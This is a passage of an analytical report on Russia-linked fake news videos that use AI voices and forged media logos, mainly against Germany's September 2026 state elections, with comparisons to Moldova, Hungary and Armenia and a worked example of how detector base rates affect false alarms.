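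These channels seem to closely match HUR's "generated speakers", if HUR meant figures on screen. But a synthetic presenter doesn't reveal who runs a channel, and people also use them to make money. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes a network that combined synthetic newsreaders with scripts by language models to exploit public interest in the war. On 2 January 2026 one of its channels, Expert News, claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Such a story may serve Moscow's interests even if the channel's owner only wanted to attract views.

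Other synthetic scenes are about the fighting in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that on 7 May 2026 a Facebook page called Soldatska Pravda ("Soldier's Truth") posted a video of an invented Ukrainian soldier. He says he hasn't been home for two years and asks whether his sacrifice is necessary. The video was viewed more than 915,000 times. No real soldier can come forward to say someone misused his face, so a fact-checker has to show that the man doesn't exist.

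Russian units have used AI to fabricate videos claiming the capture of towns they did not control, according to a Financial Times report of 9 November cited in NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). The report, published ten days before HUR's statement, supports the general idea that parts of the Russian state use AI video, but it has no direct bearing on fake news reports about European elections.

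### The 40% estimate

The figure of about 40% is the most direct measurement available of how much AI is used in the fake news reports that HUR described. Maristany de las Casas based it on ISD's collection of posts about the German elections. The study's text gives the figure as a share of videos, but the chart's caption gives it as a share of posts. If the caption is right, about 108 of the 269 posts had an AI voice. Some posts contained pictures instead of videos, and some may have repeated the same video, so the share of videos with an AI voice could differ noticeably from the share of posts.

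The wording is also cautious, saying only that the videos "seem" to use AI voice-overs. The study does not explain how the analysts recognised them. The true share could be higher if they mistook good voice clones for human speech, or lower if they mistook flat human narration for AI.

HUR did not say what share of the videos used AI. In the passage InternetUA quoted from HUR's Telegram channel, HUR called the whole group "AI videos" and said that generated speakers voiced their content. Taken literally, this means every video HUR had in mind used AI. ISD's figure suggests that roughly six in ten of Matryoshka's German election videos had no recognisable AI voice. Those videos may still contain AI captions, translations or images, but nobody has published a count of how many do.

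HUR could have meant only the videos with synthetic voices, used "AI video" loosely for everything Matryoshka makes, or watched a different set of videos from elsewhere in Central Europe. Its text doesn't make clear which. No published evidence shows that AI produces most of Russia's fake news reports, and the best estimate suggests that AI doesn't produce most of the voices.

Even so, 40% is high compared with disinformation in general. According to EDMO, 32 fact-checking organisations in the EU and Norway published 1,361 articles in June 2026, and 210 (15%) dealt with content created or altered with AI. The share had risen by four percentage points since May, probably because of a trend for AI-generated videos of World Cup fans. The comparison is rough, because fact-checkers choose what to investigate and count articles, not videos, but it suggests that Matryoshka's makers rely on AI more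 than the average creator of disinformation in Europe.

### What a detector score means

The AI-detection tool Hive gave a figure of 97% for the Marsters clip. NewsGuard specified that this applied to the audio in the latter part of the video, so it is consistent with the genuine footage of the actor at the beginning. Newspapers often use a percentage to settle whether material is AI-made, but a headline such as "video 97% fake" would be wrong here.

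Engineers train a detector program on a large number of real and synthetic recordings. It picks up statistical differences between the two groups, some too slight for people to hear or see, and scores a new recording by how closely it resembles the synthetic group. Whether 97 out of 100 recordings with a score of 97% are synthetic depends on how well the developers calibrated the tool and whether the recordings resemble the training material. Heavy compression, background music or a voice model that appeared after the training can make the score less reliable.

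Another difficulty remains even if the detector's error rates are known and low. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 videos, of which 50 are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. On average it will correctly flag 47.5 of the 50 synthetic videos. It will also flag 5% of the 950 real videos, which is another 47.5. The share of alarms that are correct is

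47.5 / (47.5 + 47.5) = 50%.

Half of the detector's alarms are false, although most people would call it 95% accurate. Real videos outnumber synthetic ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the real videos produces as many alarms as correctly flagging most of the synthetic ones.

With the same detector, the result changes a great deal if synthetic videos are more common:

| Synthetic videos per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
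|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 150 | 142.5 | 42.5 | 77% |
| 400 | 380 | 30 | 93% |

The error rates are illustrative assumptions and don't describe Hive. The last row uses a share of synthetic videos similar to ISD's estimate for Matryoshka. An alarm about a video from a known Matryoshka account therefore deserves more confidence than the same alarm about a random clip, so investigators should consider a video's source before deciding how much to trust its score.

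Using more detectors can help if they make different mistakes. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads deepfake claiming Ukraine 'mobilizes' men with mental disorders* gives three scores for one TikTok video. One program rated the soundtrack 99.9% likely to be fake, another gave a score of 89.8% for inconsistent pixels, and a third, which detects altered faces, returned 91.6%. In the example with 50 synthetic videos, two detectors with unrelated errors would both flag about 45 of the synthetic videos and only two or three of the real ones, so 95% of their joint alarms would be correct. In practice, their errors are partly related because a badly compressed upload can cause errors in several programs at once.

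Ukrinform also found that the account that posted the video was anonymous, posed as Ukrainian and contained only four other videos. This evidence doesn't depend on an AI detector. In the Marsters case, the best evidence is that the actor reappears in a campaign about a different country with a different demand, which anyone can check by watching both videos.

Detectors also can't catch fakes made without AI. Even a perfect detector would pass the Gdansk police footage, because the footage is real. It would also flag a truthful report that a broadcaster had narrated with a synthetic voice. To find out whether a story is true, fact-checkers still have to ask the supposed source or find the original pictures.

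### What AI adds to the output

Forgers made fake news reports before they had AI, but AI lets them make more, in more languages and for less money. The best evidence on quantity concerns text. *Generative propaganda* (Morgan Wack and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) examined a Russian-backed website before and after it adopted generative AI. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

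That is one site, and its operators may have changed other things at the same time. Video also involves more work than text, because someone has to find pictures and fit them to the story. Matryoshka's makers began using AI as their monthly output grew almost fourfold, but recycled stories and a wider search by researchers may account for part of that growth.

The broadest figures come from the EEAS, which recorded AI techniques in 147 of the 540 manipulation incidents it investigated in 2025, or 27%, compared with 41 incidents the year before. Part of the increase may be due to analysts getting better at noticing AI. The count includes Chinese operations and covers articles, images, translations and networks of automated accounts as well as video, so it doesn't measure what share of Russian videos are synthetic. In her foreword, Kaja Kallas called AI-generated videos and images "the new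 norm", although the EEAS recorded no AI techniques in nearly three-quarters of the incidents.

Ukraine's foreign intelligence service (SZRU) has already overstated these numbers. Its *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space* (2026) described all 540 incidents as involving AI, more than three and a half times the real figure. This looks like a careless reading of the EEAS report, but it shows how easily "Russian disinformation" becomes "AI disinformation" in an official text.

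AI has made translation easy, and the EEAS found near-identical texts in many languages. Matryoshka's makers made little use of this in their German campaign, where about nine in ten posts were in English. One of the few Spanish posts, about a candidate from the German party FDP, called the party "SvDP", an abbreviation that makes sense only if the party's name had first been translated into Russian. Maristany de las Casas considers automated translation a likely explanation.

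In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, Hanhijärvi (2026) found that AI makes existing methods cheaper and easier to scale up. She also lists tailoring content to individual users, but the EEAS saw little sign of that. According to its analysts, operators mostly use AI to keep a steady stream of material in circulation, without a clearly defined audience.

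Matryoshka's makers could now replace their borrowed footage with AI-generated scenes for little money. Alibaba charges $6 for a 30-second high-definition clip from its Wan3.0 model, according to gen-ai.news. CeMAS counted 141 distinct Matryoshka videos about the German elections in about two months. If each lasted 90 seconds and consisted entirely of Wan3.0 clips, the footage would cost roughly $2,500, not counting failed attempts. There is no evidence that Matryoshka's makers use this model.

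The makers probably have good reasons not to generate their footage with AI. Old footage is free, and a real clip of Sarah Jessica Parker is more convincing than a synthetic one with a small flaw. The EEAS judged that much of the AI material in 2025 was poor, and that average viewers could easily recognise the AI videos from Matryoshka and Storm-1516 as inauthentic. Cheaper and better models could change this quickly. For now, a synthetic voice gives the makers much of the benefit, because it lets them put any sentence over pictures they already have.

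They also don't need a Russian AI industry. Hanhijärvi found that Russia-linked operators buy or download tools on the open market, and that Russia can't spend enough to develop comparable systems. In *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, Vlahčević Lisinski (2026) cites an October 2025 threat report in which OpenAI described Russian-linked use of the Chinese model DeepSeek for influence campaigns. If an American company closes an operator's account, the operator can try a Chinese product instead.

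## The campaign against Germany's 2026 elections

Germany is the only country for which HUR gave details, and researchers had been documenting the campaign there since the summer. From 24 June 2026, Matryoshka's operators posted fake news reports about four German elections due in September. Some claimed that Germans wanted their country divided again. Others accused candidates of murder or other grave crimes, or officials of rigging the vote.

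### Four elections and an old border

Saxony-Anhalt elected its state parliament on 6 September. Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Berlin followed on 20 September, and Lower Saxony held local elections the same month. Berlin is both a city and a state, so its voters also chose twelve district assemblies, according to the city's returning officer (Landeswahlleiter für Berlin, 2026).

German state governments run schools and police forces but don't decide whether Ukraine gets weapons, so any interest Moscow had in these elections lay in national politics. DW's *Hundreds of fake posts targeting German elections* (2026) described the elections as an important test for Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose Christian Democrats (CDU) govern with the Social Democrats (SPD). The elections also gave the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which opposes sanctions on Russia and German support for Ukraine,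 its first real chance of leading a state. Polls put the party above 40% in Saxony-Anhalt, where it later won by a wide margin.

Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and the eastern half of Berlin were part of communist East Germany until it joined the Federal Republic in 1990 and took over western laws and institutions. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien quoted Lea Frühwirth, a researcher at CeMAS, in the Euronews article *Fake videos exploit Germany's East-West divide before key elections*. She said that reunification "did not take place at eye level", meaning that the two sides did not meet as equals. She added that many people in the East report deep grievances against West Germans and that structural differences persist.

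East and West Germans also differ over Russia. In a CeMAS survey from November 2022, 19% of respondents agreed that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a justified reaction to NATO provocation, and another 21% partly agreed. *Rosyjska dezinformacja w Europie Zachodniej. Niemcy* (Piekara, 2026), written for a Polish research institute in Lublin, reports that about one in three agreed in the East and one in six in the West. The survey is four years old, but it helps explain why someone working for Moscow might expect a more receptive audience in the East.

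### What investigators found, and when

German security services expected interference long before June. Early in the year, the BfV called the threat to the 2026 state elections "extremely serious" and predicted large-scale manipulation, according to UNN's *Regional elections in Germany under threat of Russian interference*, which cites the newspaper taz. The first of those elections was in Baden-Württemberg in March. The state interior ministry's *FOKUS Desinformation BW* (2026) reported that a known manipulation campaign had been active on X around that vote. Jochen Hollmann, the head of Saxony-Anhalt's domestic intelligence service, predicted in the agency's *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025* that extremists at home and actors abroad would step up their disinformation before 6 September.

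On 8 July, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien published the first figures on the new campaign. Antibot4Navalny had counted at least 49 fake videos, 12 fake newspaper covers and one image of invented graffiti in the first week. Most of the examples in their article were about East and West. By 3 August, DW had identified more than 180 fake posts on X, Bluesky and TikTok, many of them naming individual candidates.

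ntv's *Russland will offenbar deutsche Landtagswahlen beeinflussen* (2026) reported on 4 August that people in the security services were seeing more attempts to smear centrist democratic parties. According to Piekara, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman described the campaign the next day as a constant offensive sanctioned and directed by the Russian state. European Pravda's *Media* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, adds that the campaigns often targeted the AfD's local rivals.

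In August, bots on X spread posts calling a new division of Germany a "historical necessity". NewsGuard published its study of the calls to redivide the country on 11 August. On 12 August, the BfV issued a formal warning that named Matryoshka. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, quoted the warning's main points. According to the BfV, the videos were meant to polarise East and West Germany, stir up feeling against the federal government and discredit state and local politicians. The BfV said the smears mainly targeted politicians from parties whose positions did not suit Russia's strategic interests.

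Eurovision News Spotlight reported that the BfV also expected further attempts to deepen divisions, discredit officials and cast doubt on the electoral process or the results. All three kinds of attempt occurred within six weeks. The attempts to cast doubt on the election were easy to foresee, because similar operations had spread false reports of fraud before Germany's federal election in February 2025.

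Two longer studies followed on 4 September, two days before the vote in Saxony-Anhalt. Maristany de las Casas analysed the 269 posts on X that ISD had counted, and Meyer and her CeMAS colleague Julia Smirnova described 141 different videos. The totals vary partly because DW covered three platforms and ISD only one, and because NewsGuard's count of 20 covers only the redivision theme.

These findings are not all independent. Euronews, DW and NewsGuard all started from material that Antibot4Navalny had gathered, and could have repeated any mistake the group made in attributing videos to Matryoshka. ISD and CeMAS monitored the operation themselves, so their agreement with the earlier reports is stronger evidence.

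### An invented movement to divide the country

The operators used the hashtag #TimeToDivideGermany to promote dividing the country again. NewsGuard found 20 fabricated videos and news reports within two months in which German media, celebrities, business leaders and others appeared to call for the split. In the doctored clip of James Marsters, the synthetic voice says that both halves of Germany have a future only if they are divided.

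Invented surveys made this fringe idea look popular. A fake report with Der Spiegel's logo put support for redivision among Germans under 30 at more than 82%. The fake Eurostat video claimed that a majority of western Germans regretted reunification. According to DW, 64% of western German respondents in a real poll for the broadcaster ARD in October 2025 were satisfied with the state of reunification. The poll didn't ask whether reunification was a mistake, but its result is hard to reconcile with widespread regret.

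The forgers also invented reasons for East Germans to feel wronged. A fake ZDF report claimed that western landlords would rather rent to foreigners than to East Germans, which plays on resentment of both migrants and the West. Another report, under the logo of the tabloid Bild, claimed that children in the East were more likely to fall victim to paedophiles and that most of the perpetrators were West German. A fake front page declared that the West hates the East. Other posts claimed that the East received less money for security and infrastructure, that experts expected a new division by 2030, and that there were plans to rebuild the Berlin Wall.

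In a fake DW report, the operators falsely quoted Julia Klöckner, the president of the Bundestag, as calling East Germans "mentally deficient." Klöckner is a CDU politician from the western state of Rhineland-Palatinate. Easterners who already suspect western politicians of looking down on them would find this insult easier to believe than a random one.

Frühwirth said that foreign campaigns commonly try to destabilise societies by fuelling debates that are already polarised. The German videos only partly fit this pattern, because the grievances and some of the differences between East and West are real but the movement for redivision is fictitious. None of the investigators identified a genuine German organisation behind the hashtag.

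NewsGuard thought this was the first Russian campaign to push for Germany's redivision. Vladimir Putin and his predecessors used to take credit for helping to end the country's division peacefully, so NewsGuard suggested that the videos may signal a shift in Russian foreign policy. Clips of a *Buffy* actor are weak evidence of such a shift. Matryoshka's operators try out many stories with little effort, and they could promote a new border for a few weeks without any change in Kremlin policy.

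### Eric Stehr and the other candidates

Eric Stehr is a student who ran for the socialist party Die Linke in Saxony-Anhalt. He was second on the party's list, which gave him a good chance of a seat, but he was not widely known. In the summer of 2026 he came across videos about himself that seemed to come from the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), ARD, Stern TV and Spiegel TV.

In one of them, according to Piekara, the forgers used the logos of the FAZ and Spiegel TV and accused Stehr of murdering a webcam model with whom his partner had supposedly cheated on him. A police spokesperson told DW that Stehr was not under investigation and that nobody suspected him of murder. Other forgeries were about sex parties and a grading scandal at Bauhaus University in Weimar, which told DW that it had no reports of either.

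Fact-checkers can test an accusation of murder more easily than a vaguer one, because a murder involves a body, a place and a case file, and the police can say whether a case exists. In three weeks, one Matryoshka account accused the same Die Linke candidate, whom Maristany de las Casas did not name in the text, of antisemitism, sharing content that demeaned disabled people, organising political violence and sexually abusing animals. The public broadcaster ZDF asked the relevant authorities about Matryoshka's claims and learned that no proceedings were under way. But no authority can confirm that someone is not prejudiced, so a candidate accused of prejudice can only deny it.

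Stehr told DW that he felt something between amusement and helplessness. He planned to file a criminal complaint, though without much hope. Piekara quoted him as saying that reporting such videos to the police helps the statistics, but that nobody will be arrested.

Some of the other targets were better known. The operators used a video with an AI voice to accuse Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner of the CDU, of killing a professional tennis player. Berlin police told DW that no professional tennis player had recently been killed in the city. The operators also tied Olaf Lies, the SPD premier of Lower Saxony, to an invented sexual abuse scandal and targeted Manuela Schwesig, the SPD premier of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania.

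Meyer and Smirnova counted 53 politicians whom the videos falsely accused of murder, corruption, fraud, other crimes or addiction. Smirnova told DW that Russian campaigns do not usually single out candidates in regional elections. Wannenmacher (2026) also noted in *Matrjoschka*, an article for the fact-checking site Mimikama, that the clips now extended to state and local politics.

Obscure candidates are in some ways easier targets for a forger. Voters know few facts they could check a fake story against, and an online search for the candidate's name may return so little that the fake is prominent in the results. National newsrooms are also less likely to know the candidate. But hardly anyone outside the constituency cares what a list candidate in Saxony-Anhalt has done, and people inside it mostly read German, while nearly all the posts were in English.

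Making the accusations required no local knowledge. Maristany de las Casas found claims of elder abuse, organ harvesting, sex addiction, illegal party funding and vote-buying, most of them recycled from earlier campaigns. The operators reserved some of the most degrading material for women, migrants and LGBTQ people.

For most of the summer, the operators seem to have stirred up ill feeling between East and West while also targeting local politicians. Posts about Saxony-Anhalt's election, most of them aimed at identifiable candidates, began on 30 June, six days after the first posts in ISD's collection, and the BfV was still seeing calls for redivision in August. These dates do not support Piekara's description of two phases, in which the operators first stirred up ill feeling and then used it against local politicians.

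### The parties attacked and the parties spared

Of the 269 posts ISD analyzed, 103 referred to the September elections in general and rarely named a region or a candidate. They mostly attacked the federal government. The CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, were targets in 90 of them, the Greens in 20 and the SPD in 18. Another 94 posts concerned Saxony-Anhalt, a state of about two million people, and were mostly about particular candidates.

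| Election | Count by ISD | Days with posts | Parties attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| September elections in general | 103 posts | not given | CDU/CSU, Greens, SPD |
| Saxony-Anhalt | 94 posts | 9 | CDU, Greens, SPD, Die Linke, FDP |
| Lower Saxony (local) | 30 mentions | 4 | CDU, Greens, SPD, Die Linke |
| Berlin | 25 mentions | 4 | CDU, Greens, SPD, Die Linke |
| Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania | 20 mentions | 2 | CDU, Greens, SPD, Die Linke |

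Maristany de las Casas gave the last three figures as mentions of parties. One post can mention several parties, so the rows do not add up to exactly 269. In Saxony-Anhalt, for example, the 94 posts contained 110 mentions, including 30 of the CDU and 27 of the Greens.

The AfD and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), a populist party that broke away from Die Linke, are missing from the table because ISD found no posts attacking them. ISD's method is unlikely to explain this, because the analysts looked for suspicious accounts, and an account that attacked the AfD would have shown the same signs as the others. CeMAS's 53 politicians also all came from the CDU, SPD, Greens, Die Linke and FDP.

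Maristany de las Casas suggested that the operators wanted to damage established parties with experience of government. The FDP, a small pro-business party, fits this explanation well, since the operators attacked it only in Saxony-Anhalt, where it was part of the governing coalition. The explanation works less well for Die Linke in the same state, where it was in opposition.

Piekara thought the operators chose parties that support Ukraine and oppose normal relations with Moscow. Die Linke doesn't fit this explanation well either, since it has long opposed sending weapons to Ukraine. But the two spared parties, the AfD and the BSW, both want to end EU sanctions against Russia and seek closer ties with Moscow, and it is hard to find another reason for leaving out two such different parties. Smirnova saw the same preference before the 2025 federal election.

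In their investigations, DW, NewsGuard and ISD did not accuse the AfD or the BSW of taking part in the campaign, and they published no response from either party. It would be unfair to treat the fact that the campaign spared both parties as evidence that they were involved, because a party can't control whom a foreign forger targets.

In the last days before the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, the operators began targeting Chancellor Merz. He was not a candidate in any of the four elections, but they used the hashtag #StopMerzToday to portray him as a warmonger and urge people not to vote for the CDU. The fake appeals by Sarah Jessica Parker and Mike Tyson were part of this campaign.

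Some of the material amounted to incitement. On 31 August the operators posted a fake in which the actor Daniel Brühl appeared to threaten to shoot Merz. In another, the model Heidi Klum appeared to wish that the leaders of the CDU, SPD, Greens and Die Linke would die in a plane crash, over a picture of an aircraft with the faces of the parties' leading candidates in Saxony-Anhalt. Maristany de las Casas saw the growing extremity as a desperate attempt to get noticed. He may be right, but the operators had already been accusing people of murder and animal abuse since the start of the summer.

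### False reports of election fraud

Shortly before the February 2025 federal election, Germany's interior ministry warned of fake videos about the vote in Hamburg and Leipzig, according to Reuters' *Germany claims Russian disinformation targeting election with fake videos* (2025). The videos supposedly showed ballot tampering, and German authorities publicly linked them to Storm-1516. In September 2026, both operations spread stories about fraud, each in its usual style.

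DW examined five Matryoshka videos, each about a minute long, built to almost the same template and posted by an account with no followers. The videos again carried the logos of news outlets (DW, ARD, the BBC and Wired). They accused the CDU of campaigning through the social media pages of dead residents and of registering fake ballots using a database of Nazi soldiers' names. Each ended by asking viewers to share the video with family and friends. One claimed that Lars Wienand, who reports on disinformation for the news site T-Online, had evidence of CDU rigging. Wienand told DW that he had reported nothing of the kind.

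A fake report about Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania alleged a deal with prisoners' families in return for votes for the SPD. It used the design of the public broadcaster MDR, according to *Gefälschte MDR-Videos zur Wahl in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern*, an entry on Faktenfackel, a German site that catalogues fact checks. The forgers had copied the wrong station, since NDR serves Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and MDR serves Saxony-Anhalt, Saxony and Thuringia.

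The Gnida Project, a group that investigates Russian disinformation, attributed a video about postal voting to Storm-1516. The video had no news logo and needed no AI. A man in white gloves takes postal ballots out of red envelopes and draws a black cross through those marked for the AfD. He puts a CDU ballot aside, and a voice says in German that these are fine. DW found that all three spoiled ballots bore the same name and that the envelopes were already open. The ballots also lacked the hole in the top right corner that lets blind voters line up a template.

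The AfD's victory on 6 September did not fit well with the claim that officials had destroyed its votes, but the claim returned for the next elections. Faktenfackel's *Gefälschtes Video* records that on 17 September an English-language account on X posted a video of a man opening Berlin postal votes and cutting up ballots cast for the AfD. Euronews' *Redes prorrusas difunden vídeos falsos de fraude electoral en Alemania* (2026) attributed the fake Berlin recordings to Storm-1516.

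On 20 September, while Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania was voting, another video showed postal ballots from a constituency near Rostock with the AfD's line missing. The state's election authority responded the same day, according to Faktenfackel's *Gefälschte MV-Stimmzettel ohne AfD-Zeile*. *Manipulationsvorwürfe nach Wahlen in Deutschland*, from the Austrian news agency APA, covers both the cut-up ballots and the supposedly missing party. The evidence of a Russian link is weaker for the Rostock video than for the Berlin one. Faktenfackel labels the Berlin video "Storm-1516" and "Russia" but uses neither label for the Rostock video, and Euronews' *The Cube* (2026) says only that Storm-1516 had used such tactics before.

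Much of the talk of fraud came from within Germany. Ulrich Siegmund, the AfD's lead candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, wanted to restrict postal voting to justified exceptions. AfD politicians have also promoted the idea that carers or parties steer the votes of nursing home residents, but DW found no substantial evidence for this. After 440 voters in Magdeburg received duplicate ballots by mistake, an X account with the AfD's logo cited the error as proof that postal voting was defective. Officials had already cancelled the duplicates.

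One false rumour on election day started without a foreign operation. A right-wing journalist claimed that officials in Halle were illegally counting postal votes before the polls closed. He relied on the live blog of the newspaper Die Zeit, which had wrongly described preparatory work as counting and later corrected the entry.

Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* describes a YouTube video in which a deepfake newsreader warns that the established parties could rig the postal vote in Saxony-Anhalt to cheat the AfD of victory. The video was one of many like it. As with the YouTube channels fronted by invented experts, it is not clear who made it.

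### How much HUR added

Almost everything that HUR said about methods and targets in November matches something that others had already published about Germany.

| HUR's description, 19 November | Earlier finding on the German campaign |
|---|---|
| Videos with the logos of reputable media | Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 8 July |
| Generated voices | DW, 3 August, on the Wegner video |
| False accusations of crimes and indecency | DW, 3 August |
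| Invented statements by politicians | NewsGuard, 11 August, on Klöckner |
| Calls to divide Germany again | NewsGuard, 11 August |
| Attacks on politicians who oppose Moscow | BfV, 12 August |
| Similar methods in earlier elections abroad | Maristany de las Casas, 4 September |

The match is weakest for the invented statements. Klöckner's supposed insult clearly fits, but the German campaign attributed most of its false quotations to actors and other celebrities.

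In the passages that InternetUA reproduced, HUR gave no new videos, dates, targets or figures for Germany. It added only one claim to the BfV's published findings, that Russia's intelligence services were responsible, and the rest of its account of Germany could have come from public sources.

HUR even left out details that would have helped its case. It described the calls for redivision separately from the AI videos, although NewsGuard had found a synthetic voice in the Marsters clip three months earlier. It did not mention that the operators spared the AfD and the BSW, although that is some of the best public evidence of whose interests the campaign served. Two months after the last of the September votes, it also spoke of growing election disinformation in Central Europe without saying whether Germany was still a target.

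## The same methods in other European elections

HUR accused Russian services of targeting EU countries, especially those in Central Europe, and said they had used similar methods earlier in Eastern Europe and the South Caucasus. The evidence for the earlier cases is strong, because governments and several research groups separately documented Matryoshka and Storm-1516 in Moldova and Armenia. Within the EU, the campaign in Hungary is also well documented, but the one in France is less so. Nearly everything known about the campaign in Spain comes from one anonymous group.

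### Moldova, September 2025

Moldova is a former Soviet republic of about 2.5 million people between Romania and Ukraine. Its president, Maia Sandu, wants it to join the EU. In April 2025 parliament set an election for 28 September. Matryoshka's operators, who had published no false stories about Moldova in the previous year, then began producing about three a week. In *Russia's Latest Target*, a NewsGuard study, Maitland, Roache and Lee (2025) counted 39 of these stories by mid-July, imitating 23 media outlets, including the BBC, The Economist and Vogue.

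One of these stories spread unusually far. In late May 2025 a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted a video with the BBC's logo. Citing the investigative group Bellingcat, the video claimed that 42% of the absentee ballots in the 2024 presidential election, which Sandu won, came from dead people. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, told NewsGuard that the whole video was fabricated. Other accounts reposted it on X, Facebook and Instagram. In early June it reached the Pravda network, a group of about 150 anonymous websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, and in mid-June 50 TikTok accounts posted similar videos within 24 hours.

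In July, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT why dead people had cast 42% of the absentee ballots. The chatbot attributed this to outdated voter lists and cited a Pravda article. The question contained the false claim, so the test doesn't show that ChatGPT would have raised it unprompted.

The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, through which G7 governments share findings on foreign interference, counted more than 450 items aimed at the election and linked them to known Russian operations with high confidence. Until August 2025, Matryoshka produced more than half of the Russian material. In the last weeks before the vote, most of it came from Operation Undercut, which combined AI voice-overs and AI images with screenshots of real news reports. When X removed Undercut's Moldovan accounts on 22 September, the operators replaced them within 24 hours.

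Storm-1516 made fewer items, but they drew the most attention. Its operators set up at least 45 websites that posed as Moldovan or Romanian media. They circulated a supposedly leaked recording of the speaker of parliament, Igor Grosu, saying that Moldovans would go to the Ukrainian front if the EU asked. They also forged a letter recommending stricter conscription rules, with the signature of Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. Another item was a video, almost certainly staged, of a man burning ballots marked for pro-Russian parties.

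The operators used AI for some of this, though often not in the fake news reports. Weeks before the vote, they released a deepfake of Sandu rapping in Russian about her own incompetence. They made it with Luma AI, a commercial video generator, according to AFP's *Russia-linked disinfo campaign targets Moldovan election* (2025). HUR described AI-made videos disguised as news, but the most obvious AI video in Moldova openly mocked Sandu and didn't resemble a news broadcast, and the fake BBC report was believable because of its logo.

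The SVR, a Russian intelligence service, also took part under its own name. Five days before the election, it issued a press release that falsely accused the EU and NATO of planning to occupy Moldova, and at least 33 articles repeated the accusation. The press release is rare proof that one of HUR's suspects tried to influence a specific election, but it was a written statement, not a covert video.

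Sandu's pro-European camp came out of the election stronger, as Donguy (2025) noted in *Operation Matryoshka*.

### Hungary, April 2026

Hungary's election on 12 April mattered to Moscow because Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had repeatedly blocked EU aid to Ukraine. His challenger, Péter Magyar of the Tisza party, had promised not to send Ukraine troops or aid, but analysts expected him to move Hungary closer to the European mainstream.

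Matryoshka's operators mostly attacked Ukrainians. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* reports that NewsGuard found five new false claims in three days in March (Lee and Roache, 2026). One video carried Microsoft's logo and claimed that Ukrainian hackers were attacking Hungarian airports and banks. Another fake report claimed that Zelensky had sent an "HIV squad" of women to infect Hungarian men. A fake Le Monde video accused a Ukrainian artist of poisoning Hungarian dogs (Euronews, 2026). The operators also portrayed Orbán as a victim in videos about an invented assassination attempt and a possible coup (Daily News Hungary, *Russian disinformation network spreads fake assassination and coup claims about Orbán*).

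EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) reports that all the Matryoshka posts that the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz examined were in English. Suspicious email accounts also sent many of the posts to Lakmusz.

Storm-1516's operators worked harder to reach Hungarians. In one case they spread an image made to look like a news broadcast, in which Magyar told a rally that Hungary needed conscription to prepare for war, though Tisza's manifesto explicitly ruled it out. The Gnida Project found that a Facebook page registered as a beauty salon had paid for two advertisements with the claim, which reached more than 20,000 people in Hungary, most of them over 50. This account comes from *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary's elections* (Paternoster, 2026), which also reports that ISD found six new Storm-1516 websites, all registered within two weeks. One posed as Euronews and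 claimed that Magyar had insulted Donald Trump.

The operators ran separate sites for Hungarians and for foreigners, which the Gnida Project called a tactical shift. English speakers also saw a fake Sky News report that Magyar had withdrawn from the race. Lakmusz analysed three smear campaigns aimed at Hungarians, each built around a new website. The targets were a priest who had criticised Orbán and two Tisza politicians. The priest was accused of paedophilia, and one of the politicians was alleged to have links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

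In *Hungary for more?*, Clemson University researchers Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) also documented Storm-1516's campaign. They found invented news outlets, influencers who were probably paid, and a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa.

The Hungarian videos that best match HUR's phrase "generated speakers" have no proven link to Russia. Lee and Roache found 34 anonymous TikTok accounts that had posted hundreds of AI videos against Magyar. On one of them, an AI newsreader presented six reports about Magyar's supposed anger problems and interviewed experts who were also AI-generated. NewsGuard could not trace the accounts to an owner. TikTok confirmed they belonged to a covert influence operation but did not name a country in the statement NewsGuard quoted. Orbán's party and its allies also used AI video heavily, so a synthetic newsreader in Hungarian was not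 evidence of Russian involvement.

According to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, experts attributed at least 90% of the campaign's disinformation to Hungarians themselves, mainly Orbán's party. Magyar's party won two-thirds of the seats.

### Armenia, June 2026

Armenia is formally a Russian ally, but Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan has turned towards the EU, and in 2025 parliament passed a law to begin the accession process. Armenia's election on 7 June 2026 is the only one in the South Caucasus for which the evidence closely matches HUR's description.

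*All operations on Armenia*, an ISD study (Bodnar and N., 2026), collected about 500 Matryoshka posts from X, Bluesky, TikTok and Telegram between 1 January and 7 May. More than 100 were about Armenia, and only Ukraine and France were the subject of more. The operators falsely accused Pashinyan of rigging the election and hiding a cancer diagnosis, and claimed that his wife was having an affair. They imitated more than 50 organisations and people, including Politico, Netflix, OpenAI and the British and French intelligence agencies.

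About two dozen of the videos combined real footage of celebrities with what sounded like AI-generated speech against Pashinyan. Over two days in April, the operators released nine such videos, each appearing to show a different celebrity urging Armenians not to let him win. They used the same format against Chancellor Merz in September. ISD gave no figure for Armenian videos with an anonymous AI narrator, so the 40% estimate for Germany has no Armenian equivalent.

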